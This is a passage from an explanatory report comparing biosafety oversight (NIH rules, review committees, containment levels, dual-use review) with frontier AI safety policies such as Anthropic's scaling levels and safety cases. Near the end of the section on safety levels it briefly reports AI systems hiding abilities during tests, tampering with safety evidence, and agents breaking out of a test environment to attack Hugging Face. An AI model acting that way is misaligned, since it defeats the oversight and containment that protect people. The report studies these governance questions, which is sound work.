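Many committees also lack money and trained staff. Gillum and Vogel (2022) report that biosafety jobs often pay badly and that turnover is high. Federal research grants do not pay for biosafety staff as part of a project, so institutions must find the money elsewhere. A committee without enough trained staff may not get the information it needs to judge a proposal. New employees can't always learn from records, because some institutions never wrote down how they ran their riskiest programmes.

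Biosafety professionals make similar complaints. ABSA International (2026), the association that grew out of the 1955 meeting at Fort Detrick, surveyed its members in 2025 and 2026 about changing the NIH's rules. One member wrote that institutions interpret laboratory safety in "wildly" different ways, and wanted the NIH to consider an institution's safety record when it awards grants. Another feared that administrators with no laboratory experience would grant approvals without scrutiny. Several wanted their committees to have the same standing as those that review research on people and animals. The comments are anonymous and voluntary, so they can't show how common these problems are, but they suggest that Wheelis's worry persisted twenty years later.

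### The NIH's plan to replace the Guidelines

In September 2025 the NIH announced that it would modernise its biosafety rules. The agency said in its launch statement that this would be a chance for university leaders to reconsider whether their biosafety committees get as much support as other review committees. It held six regional listening sessions and published a draft policy, *Request for Comment*, on 19 August 2026.

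The draft would close the gap for natural pathogens by covering any microbe that causes human disease, whether or not anyone has altered its genes. It would also cover toxins and prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases, but would no longer cover engineered plants. It would apply at any institution that receives NIH money for any purpose, whereas the current rules apply only if the money supports genetic engineering. Companies and hobbyists without NIH funding would still not be covered, although the NIH encourages them to follow the policy and has asked for ideas on persuading them.

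Institutions would also need the NIH's approval to do any of this work. At present they register a committee and update the list of members each year. Under the draft, a senior official would have to submit a written assurance that the institution will comply, and the NIH could refuse, restrict or withdraw it. Each assurance would last up to four years. Approval for a single project would last up to three, after which the researcher would have to submit a full new application.

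The most practical change would reduce the committee's workload. The full committee now has to consider every experiment that needs its approval, but the draft would let one member or a small group approve lower-risk work, such as research on natural microbes in risk group 2, and report the decision at the next meeting. According to the NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (NIH, 2026), committees could also reduce containment for group 2 microbes without asking the NIH. The NIH would still make the first decision on reducing containment for groups 3 and 4, and would decide how to contain new, unclassified microbes, including those designed with the help of AI.

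The draft is close to what ABSA International had asked for in March 2026. The association wanted wider coverage and three tiers of review, with the full committee concentrating on the riskiest work. But it would have let researchers start some low-risk experiments once they had registered them, while all three of the draft's tiers require prior approval.

ABSA International also warned against requiring biosafety officers to hold advanced degrees or professional certificates. It said this would keep people out of a field that is already short of them, because many can't qualify for a certificate until the middle of their careers. It warned against restricting who can serve as a community member too, saying that federal limits on how far away these members may live and federal judgements about their conflicts of interest already make them hard to find. The draft keeps the two outside members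 but only encourages institutions to open meetings to the public. Members who step aside because of a conflict would still count towards the quorum.

The NIH took comments on the draft policy until 19 October. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative Listening Session 6* (2026) scheduled the final policy for autumn 2026, and under the draft it will take effect six months after publication, so the existing Guidelines will apply until at least spring 2027. Meanwhile, FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that institutions must set up another body, called an institutional review entity, under the July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research.

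### Review committees for AI research

Jordan, then a professor of public administration at Virginia Tech, noticed that people kept calling for AI review boards without saying how one would work. She compared the committees that review research on people, on animals and on engineered organisms. She thought the last of these, the biosafety committee, was the best model for AI because it deals with the most uncertain science.

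In her design, each institution would have its own AI research committee of at least seven members, with expertise in AI design and programming and at least one member from outside the institution. She also wanted someone to speak on behalf of AI systems as they become more capable, much as a vet speaks for the animals on an animal research committee. The institution would have to assure a government agency that it would comply, and a public register would list its projects. A federal committee, which Congress would have to authorise, would take the most serious cases.

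Researchers would classify their projects into four AI risk groups. Group 1 projects pose no threat to people's welfare or their ability to make decisions, such as Jordan's example of a program that adjusts a game to its player. Group 2 includes software that helps doctors with diagnosis, because doctors might lose the ability to diagnose patients without it. Group 3 includes robots that form emotional bonds with people. Group 4 is for systems that could do irreparable harm and are unlikely to have countermeasures soon, such as a superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control. A researcher could start a group 1 project after notifying the local committee, but would need its approval for group 2. Projects in groups 3 and 4 would generally go to the federal committee too.

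A modern AI model is hard to fit into this scheme. The same model can help with a game, a diagnosis and an attack on a computer network, so it could belong in several groups at once. Jordan's review levels also overlap, with group 3 projects appearing in three of them. A more serious problem is that a developer who trains a larger model does not know in advance everything it will be able to do, whereas a biologist who wants to alter dengue virus starts with a microbe that doctors have studied for decades. A committee that classified an AI project before training would often have to guess what the model could do.

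Jordan also warned that committees can become slow and bureaucratic, that powerful interests can capture them, and that researchers evade rules they consider unfair. She thought a committee would have little authority unless a powerful enough agency backed it. Such an agency is the hardest part of the biosafety model to reproduce for AI companies, which do not depend on federal grants.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020 with an AI grant programme, withholds grant money until researchers have completed a review. Applicants write a short statement about the harm their research could do to society and how they will reduce it. A panel of academics from different fields reads the statement and may ask for changes or further discussion. The process considers harm to society as a whole, whereas ordinary ethics review protects the people who take part in a study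 but mostly ignores everyone else. It also happens early enough to change the research, while a conference's ethics reviewers see a finished paper.

*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals. The panel most often raised possible harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people the research would affect, dual use, and unrepresentative data. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the review again, and 58 per cent said it had influenced the design of their project. Few people answered, so the margin of error on the 58 per cent figure runs from 37 to 77 per cent.

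These results suggest that the review was not a great burden, which is notable because researchers often complain about ethics boards. But they are the opinions of researchers whose grants depended on the reviewers' approval, and they don't show that the review prevented any harm. The method also works only while researchers want the money, so a company or a researcher with a different grant could skip the review.

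### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a stricter kind of prior approval, in which developers of frontier models would need a safety case before a training run could continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Like the dengue researcher's registration document, it requires the person who wants to go ahead to justify doing so. It is stricter because the developer has to show that the precautions will work, while the biologist can mostly choose precautions from an established list.

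Reviewers could also approve a training run in stages, because a developer can save a partly trained model, test it and then decide whether to carry on. They could look at what the model can already do and judge whether the safeguards are good enough for the next stage, rather than guess about the finished model, as Jordan's scheme would require. They would still have to predict how much the model might improve before the next test.

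Whether a safety case amounts to approval depends on who can reject it. Britain has required operators of offshore oil platforms to write safety cases since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A government regulator has to accept each one. If an AI company's own managers accepted its safety case, this would resemble a biosafety committee with no outside members and no NIH oversight.

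An outside reviewer would help, but isn't enough. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, with advice from an outside firm, QinetiQ. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the case was full of errors and had missed serious fire hazards. Many of those involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI company that has already spent heavily on a training run would have at least as strong a reason to expect a favourable answer.

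The NIH lets local committees approve work on familiar microbes but decides for itself how to handle unfamiliar ones. Under the draft policy, a committee may not approve work on a new, unclassified microbe until the NIH has decided how to contain it. A frontier model is usually unfamiliar in the same way, since few people have handled anything as capable. By that reasoning, a government body should decide whether the largest training runs continue, while companies review their own routine work.

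A committee that approves frontier training runs would struggle to find staff. A university can ask a microbiologist from another department to read a colleague's proposal, but many of the people who understand frontier training work for the companies that do it, and a company won't want a rival's employees to read its plans. An evaluator such as METR, which has agreed to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, could do some of the technical work. METR has no legal power to stop a run, so its findings would have more effect if a regulator could act on them.

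Speed is also a problem. The Los Angeles biosafety committee met on 14 January 2026 and next on 11 February. A four-week wait matters little to a biologist with a three-year project, but an AI developer that had to wait that long at several stages could lose its lead, which Amodei puts at a few months at most. To avoid such delays, reviewers would have to follow a training run as it happened and agree beforehand which test results would stop it. That would be expensive, but it seems feasible because there are few frontier training runs at once.

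Nobody could review every AI experiment this way. Developers test and adjust their models constantly, and much of this work is too small to justify a safety case. Biosafety officials faced the same difficulty and exempted whole classes of experiments, but only after several years of research on the bacteria involved. AI regulators could start by using computing power to decide which runs need review, since a developer knows the amount before a run begins. But small runs and approved runs can also go wrong. The model that got limited internet access at OpenAI in September did so through a configuration error, which a reviewer reading the experiment's plan would probably not have seen.

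## Containment levels for laboratories and safety levels for AI models

A biosafety committee that approves an experiment also decides what kind of laboratory the experiment needs. American biologists choose among four biosafety levels, and AI companies have copied these levels more openly than any other part of biosafety.

### Choosing a biosafety level

The standard American guide is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the NIH first published in 1984. The sixth edition came out in 2020.

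As in the dengue example, a researcher starts with the microbe's risk group and then considers the work she plans to do. Shaking or spinning a liquid can throw fine droplets into the air, and people can inhale them without noticing. Large volumes, high concentrations, needles and infected animals also increase the risk. She then proposes a biosafety level.

A laboratory's containment level determines how people work, what safety equipment they use and what features the building must have. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below.

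| Level | Typical microbes | Practices and equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, such as laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Work on an open bench, with gloves and eye protection as needed | A door and a sink for washing hands |
| BSL-2 | Microbes that cause moderately serious disease, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and a ventilated safety cabinet for work that could splash or create droplets | Self-closing doors, an eyewash station and a way to sterilise waste |
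| BSL-3 | Microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | A safety cabinet for all open work with the microbe, and sometimes respirators | Two sets of self-closing doors, and air that flows inwards and does not recirculate |
| BSL-4 | Microbes that often kill and have no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, and a shower on the way out | A separate building or isolated zone, with filtered exhaust air and treated liquid waste |

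A microbe's risk group and its biosafety level often have the same number, but they can differ. The NIH puts HIV in risk group 3, but a hospital laboratory can test patients' blood for it at BSL-2, because the virus doesn't normally spread through the air and a blood sample contains fairly little of it. For researchers who grow the virus in small quantities, the manual recommends a BSL-2 room with BSL-3 practices. A company that grows HIV in industrial volumes needs a BSL-3 building as well. The precautions increase with the amount of virus that an accident would expose people to.

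### How an advisory manual becomes binding

The manual describes itself as advisory, so nobody can prosecute a scientist simply for ignoring it. Its force comes from other rules. Institutions that hold select agents must have a written biosafety plan, and the regulations direct them to consider the manual when they write it. Federal inspectors use checklists based largely on the manual. The NIH Guidelines describe the four levels in very similar terms, and institutions must follow those descriptions in genetic engineering work to keep their grants. Agencies can also require compliance with the manual in other grants and contracts, and universities can require it of their staff.

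American workplace safety law requires employers to protect their staff from serious hazards that their industry recognises, and an inspector can cite the manual to show that a hazard was well known.

This arrangement lets specialists revise the manual without asking Congress to change a law. But a private laboratory covered by neither the funding conditions nor the select-agent rules may face little more than workplace safety law.

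### Weakening the organism

Biologists can also use biological containment, which means making the organism itself less able to survive an escape. The participants at Asilomar had hoped for such bacteria, and by 1976 Roy Curtiss and his colleagues at the University of Alabama had made a suitable strain of *E. coli*. It could not make certain substances that it needed to grow, and the bile in a human gut would kill it. For this grade of weakened bacterium, the NIH wanted no more than one in 100 million to survive outside the laboratory or to pass the added DNA to another organism that survived there.

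For some experiments, the first NIH Guidelines let researchers make up for a less elaborate laboratory by using a weaker bacterium. But weak bacteria are also hard to grow on purpose, and many researchers found Curtiss's strain frustrating. Biologists still use the principle. Gene therapy researchers, for example, can usually work at BSL-2 with stripped-down versions of HIV that deliver genes into cells but can't multiply there.

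An AI model that became harmless once it left the company's computers would be very useful. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this is a poor substitute for biological containment because a thief with the weights can retrain the model. In its first safety policy, Anthropic said someone could almost certainly remove this kind of safeguard for less than 1 per cent of the cost of training the model. It therefore judged a model's danger by what the model could do without its safeguards. A closer equivalent would be to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, but a capable model might still work some of it out or look it up.

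### Anthropic's levels in 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and said it had modelled its AI Safety Levels "loosely" on the biosafety levels (Anthropic, 2023). The policy covered only catastrophes, such as an event that killed thousands of people and would not have happened without AI.

ASL-1 covered systems that obviously posed no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered Anthropic's models at the time, which could give some information about biological weapons but weren't reliable enough to be much more useful than a search engine. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

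Each level had containment measures to protect the weights and deployment measures to govern the model's use. For ASL-3, Anthropic said it would make the weights hard for criminals to steal and expensive for states to steal. It also said no one would use the model until experts had spent at least "many dozens of hours" on each dangerous subject trying and failing to get seriously harmful help from it. Biosafety levels include little that resembles these deployment measures, because laboratories don't offer their microbes to customers.

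Anthropic planned to test a model every three months, and also whenever its "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. The tests were meant to set off an alarm early enough that a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous threshold. A model that just missed setting off the alarm could grow only fourfold before the next test, which would leave it short of that threshold.

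The arithmetic works only if a model's abilities grow smoothly and someone can measure the gap. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its methods.

Anthropic pledged to pause training if a test triggered a warning before the next level's containment measures were ready. It could resume only after showing that the warning was false or putting the measures in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI, but said it would consult governments first.

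A footnote explained how a model could move down a level. Anthropic measured risk against what people could already do with tools such as search engines, so better defences against biological attack might justify weaker safeguards. But another company's release of an equally dangerous model would not, because weakening safeguards in response could start a "race to the bottom".

### The comparison with British guidance

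In October 2023 the British government published guidance on how AI companies should increase their models' capabilities responsibly. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, checked Anthropic's policy against the seven practices from that guidance that they thought mattered most. They called the policy a commendable first step but found several weaknesses.

Their main complaint was that the thresholds were too vague to verify, because experts could easily disagree about whether a model had "substantially" increased a risk. Anthropic's early idea was that ASL-4 would apply once AI had become the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. One published estimate put the chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people above 1 per cent a year even without AI, so AI might have to add roughly another 1 per cent a year before ASL-4 applied.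 Regulators of other dangerous industries are much stricter. The loosest limit that Anderson-Samways and colleagues found for accidents that kill 1,000 people or more was one in 10,000 years, a hundredth of that risk. The ASL-4 threshold would also rise if ordinary terrorists became more dangerous, even without any change in AI.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues suggested setting numerical limits on risk, like those other regulators use. This would make the policy clearer on paper but hard for companies to apply. An engineer can estimate how often a chemical tank fails from the records of many similar tanks, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. A number might therefore mostly shift the argument from what "substantially" means to how someone arrived at the estimate. Anderson-Samways and colleagues accept that very small probabilities are hard to measure and would use descriptive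 thresholds as well.

They also noted that Anthropic had made almost no commitment to tell governments when a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic planned to have outsiders verify its results only at ASL-4, but they wanted outside verification to start at ASL-3. They thought the commitment to pause was one of the policy's best features and urged other companies to adopt it.

Defenders of the policy had already answered some of these points. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic called the commitments its "current best guess" and said that, unlike the fairly stable biosafety levels, they would need rapid revision. It also argued that a company has a strong reason to solve a safety problem if it must do so before it can build a bigger model. In October 2023, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that such policies were a better kind of pause than an immediate halt, because they set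 out in advance what would make a company stop and what it would have to do to start again. This is a good answer to people who wanted a pause with no end condition, but it depends on the company keeping to the conditions when they become inconvenient.

### ASL-3 takes effect

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. "ASL-3" now meant a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. Staff now had to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold, rather than rely on tests fixed in advance. They had to do full assessments every six months instead of every three. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. It also reported some lapses under the old policy, including tests finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance.

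The rewrite also narrowed the purpose of the safeguards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that the old policy referred to containment, which covers both a model escaping and someone stealing it, while the new one referred only to security.

In March 2025, Anthropic set out four main thresholds. Two concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use such a weapon. It would cross the higher one if it could substantially help a moderately well-funded state programme. The other two thresholds concerned whether a model could do the job of a junior Anthropic researcher and whether it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, saying that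 thresholds don't naturally come in groups.

A smaller change followed on 14 May, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal the weights. Anthropic reasoned that amateurs were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal one. Biosecurity officials have taken the threat from insiders more seriously since the anthrax letters of 2001.

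Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the lower weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, and its policy required treating such a model as if it were above the threshold. A careful biologist would treat an unfamiliar microbe in much the same way. The new safeguards included tighter security for the model's weights, as well as separate AI programs, called classifiers, that check conversations for dangerous content and block it.

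The scheme's main success was that Anthropic named a danger in advance, tested for it and strengthened its safeguards while the evidence was still uncertain. The week before, it had made the security standard easier to meet.

### Version 3.0 and what is left of the levels

The next thresholds proved harder to judge. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet replace a junior researcher, but that this was becoming difficult to rule out confidently and that doing so depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the unconditional pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more open to scrutiny.

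Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, explains the change. If one company stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to doing the latter alone.

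This argument is serious, but it doesn't fully explain the timing. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Its competitors were also racing when it made the pledge in 2023, and the 2023 version already had an exception for emergencies. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and widened the exception.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models are managing the risk well, it will delay until it matches them. In most other cases it may pause but has not promised to. With leads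 as short as Amodei describes, the first case may never arise. The second would require strong evidence about what happens inside other companies.

Anthropic may now also justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. If this argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. In 2023, Anthropic refused to use other companies' models as an excuse for weaker safeguards.

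Anthropic now uses the levels mostly to describe current practice. It still uses "ASL-3" for the protections it has in place against chemical and biological misuse, and says it will maintain or improve them. But it no longer defines the safeguards for more capable models as levels, because it found lists of required controls too rigid. It never produced a full ASL-4 standard. For future models, its policy calls for developers to make "a strong argument" that the risk is low, which is close to the safety case that OpenAI later proposed.

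The policy's two lists differ most clearly on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic thinks the whole industry would probably need security that can withstand most hacking operations by the most capable states, but for itself it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

Two kinds of document now serve much of the purpose intended for the higher safety levels. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and must get an outside review if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as public but not "hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of these goals in October 2026 by building an automated system to look for ways around its biological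 weapons classifiers. Anthropic compared this system with the outside researchers it pays to find such flaws.

### Crossing the research threshold

The threshold for automating AI research was first seriously tested in November 2026. A company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress takes one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in one year.

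Anthropic had revised this definition in July to make clear that a constant overall pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company said the threshold was meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

METR then reviewed Anthropic's August report with access to internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

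On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

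Under the 2023 policy, a company without the next level's safeguards would have had to stop training at this point. Version 3.4 has no such automatic stop. At this threshold, Anthropic itself plans to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research and publish the results for outside review. The delay to pretraining that Anthropic announced later that month was a separate decision.

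### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels for each kind of danger it tracks. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards while still in development. In hacking, for example, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said in the framework it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level.

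In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and it stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model for hacking, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

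The designation had some effect, since OpenAI interrupted valuable work and restricted a product. But OpenAI itself decided what level Astra had reached, wrote the safeguards that level required and judged when they were good enough. The process took less than a month from the first warning to the release.

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and recommends a degree of security for each. The company tests models for early warnings that they are nearing these levels, so that it has time to prepare.

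All three companies now make some allowance for their rivals. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that how far it follows its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures. OpenAI said the same year that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Biosafety levels have no such clause, so a university can't run a BSL-3 experiment at BSL-2 on the grounds that another university does.

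### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

A biologist can usually look up the dangers of a familiar microbe before starting work, but an AI developer can't do this with a new model. Anthropic acknowledged this difference in 2023, noting that its higher safety levels described systems nobody had built. Tests can also miss much of what a model can do. Anderson-Samways and colleagues mention a study in which a model gave better answers when the researchers offered it an imaginary tip. If such an offer can change the result, a poor score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

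But biologists also had to guess at the danger when they agreed on containment levels at Asilomar, and a defender of Anthropic could fairly say that its levels deserve the same patience. The biologists lowered their levels after years of experiments on how the bacteria behaved. Anthropic gave some reasons of this kind for its changes, especially in 2024, but it dropped the pledge to pause mainly because of what its competitors might do, which is not evidence that the models are safer.

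The two scales also differ at the top. Engineers know how to build a BSL-4 laboratory, and dozens operate around the world. A virologist without access to one can wait or send her samples elsewhere. In 2023 Anthropic warned that higher AI levels might need safeguards that no one had yet invented, and three years later no AI company, including Anthropic, had shown that it could reliably protect model weights from the most capable states. The first company to reach the top level therefore has no proven safeguards to adopt, and must either stop or continue with whatever precautions it has.

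Government agencies write the biosafety manual with advice from scientists, and laboratories can't change it, whereas AI companies write their own standards. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in under three years, while the manual went through six editions in 36 years. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that changes quickly, but outsiders have to read each new version to find out which commitments remain. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. This gives the frameworks some legal force, much as grants and regulations do for the manual, but the companies still decide most of what the frameworks contain. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

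The analogy is weakest if a model can work against its own containment. A virus can mutate, but it can't look for a way out, notice that someone is testing it, or tamper with a safety assessment, so the designers of a BSL-4 laboratory's filters, airlocks and suits never had to plan for any of this. In 2023 Anthropic feared that an ASL-4 model might hide its abilities during tests. By July 2026 it warned in its policy that AI systems might do much of the research behind a safety assessment, and said that assessors should consider whether the systems had tampered with the evidence. That month OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

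## Government review of dual-use biological research

Dual-use review considers whether scientists should do an experiment at all, and whether they should publish the details, given what someone else could do with them. Biosafety committees and containment levels mostly address how to do the experiment safely. A BSL-4 laboratory can contain a dangerous virus, but it cannot prevent someone from misusing a published paper that explains how the researchers made it.

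Officials first have to define which dual-use research needs review. They can list pathogens, which makes the rule easy to follow but misses any microbe that officials did not think of. Or they can describe outcomes, such as a virus that spreads more easily, and require review of any experiment likely to produce one. This covers new microbes, but someone has to predict an experiment's result before it is done. Starting in 2012, US policy relied heavily on lists, but it dropped them in July 2026.

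### The Fink report

In 2001, Australian researchers reported that they had altered a mousepox virus, hoping to make mice infertile as a form of pest control. The virus unexpectedly killed the mice, including many vaccinated ones. The US National Research Council discussed this case in a 2004 report, known as the Fink report after its committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink.

The report identified seven kinds of experiment that someone should review before they start. These were experiments that would:

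- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or make a harmless microbe cause disease
- make a pathogen more transmissible
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen evade diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The categories did not depend on a list of pathogens, so they could cover the mousepox experiment even though mousepox does not infect people.

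Fink's committee wanted institutional biosafety committees to review these experiments first and pass the hard cases to a national committee at the NIH. It wanted scientists and journals to keep deciding what to publish. The government created the national biosecurity board that the report recommended, but did not require anyone to look for the seven kinds of experiment until 2012.

### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

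In autumn 2011, the government asked the board to review two papers on the H5N1 ferret experiments that led to the influenza researchers' pause of 2012. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had sent one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison the other to *Nature*. Both teams had NIH funding.

In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could only advise the journals, which agreed to wait but wanted the government to find a way to give the missing details to people who needed them. Someone would have had to decide which of the world's influenza researchers and health officials qualified, and then trust them all to keep the details secret. Export controls and freedom-of-information law made this even harder.

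Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had made it clearer that ferrets infected with his virus through the air had not died. The board had also heard more about how the findings might help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds, and some of the information it received was secret. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result.

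The Dutch government had a stronger legal tool in export controls. It told Fouchier that he needed a licence under EU rules to send his paper to an American journal, because doing so would count as exporting sensitive technology. Fouchier replied that the rules exempted basic scientific research, but he eventually applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. Erasmus Medical Center went to court over whether he had needed one. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling the question.

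Both governments had acted very late, after the viruses had been made and many people had read the papers or heard the results at conferences. Withholding a few pages could only make the experiments harder to copy. US officials therefore turned to reviewing research before funding it.

### Lists of agents, 2012 to 2017

The first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) came out on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second meeting on the H5N1 papers. It required federal agencies to check the research they funded for seven experimental effects, most of which came from the Fink report. But it applied only to work with 15 agents and toxins, including H5N1, Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium.

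In February 2013 the U.S. government set out extra requirements for funding some H5N1 research and proposed duties for universities. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, report that some advocates of tougher oversight were still dissatisfied.

The final rules for universities followed in September 2014, after institutions and researchers had submitted 38 comments, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*. From 2015, federally funded scientists who worked with any of the 15 agents had to tell their institution. A committee called an institutional review entity then decided whether the work could produce one of the seven effects and was therefore potentially DURC. If it was, the institution had to tell the funder and write a plan to reduce the risk.

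The list kept the workload manageable, since most biologists never work with any of the 15 agents. But it included no coronaviruses, even though SARS had killed hundreds of people in 2003 and MERS had appeared in 2012.

A separate policy filled part of this gap. The Congressional Research Service (2025) traces it to the review of risks and benefits that accompanied the 2014 funding pause. In January 2017, the White House told departments how to review research that might create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The term covered pathogens that researchers had made more transmissible or virulent and that were likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted its own version of the policy that December.

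The 2017 framework had no list, but it relied on the funding agency to notice that a project might qualify and refer it to a committee at the department. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the department had received only three referrals. Agencies were supposed to refer research that they "reasonably anticipated" would create such a pathogen, but the auditors found that nobody had defined how likely that had to be.

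### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

In May 2024 the White House combined the rules for dual-use research of concern (DURC) and pandemic pathogens. The new policy expanded the list of agents that needed institutional review and kept a second, stricter category for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, whether or not they were on the list. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, but notes that the rules were narrower than a proposal from the previous year.

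The policy pleased people who usually disagreed. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report in the *New York Times* that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance. He mainly objected that the government would not publish details of the risky projects it reviewed. Scientists who worried about impeding useful research were also largely optimistic. An opinion piece in the same newspaper, summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, called the policy the world's clearest set of rules for this kind of science but argued that Congress should extend the stricter category to research without federal funding.

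The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it and required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. In July, the Congressional Research Service (2025) wrote that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

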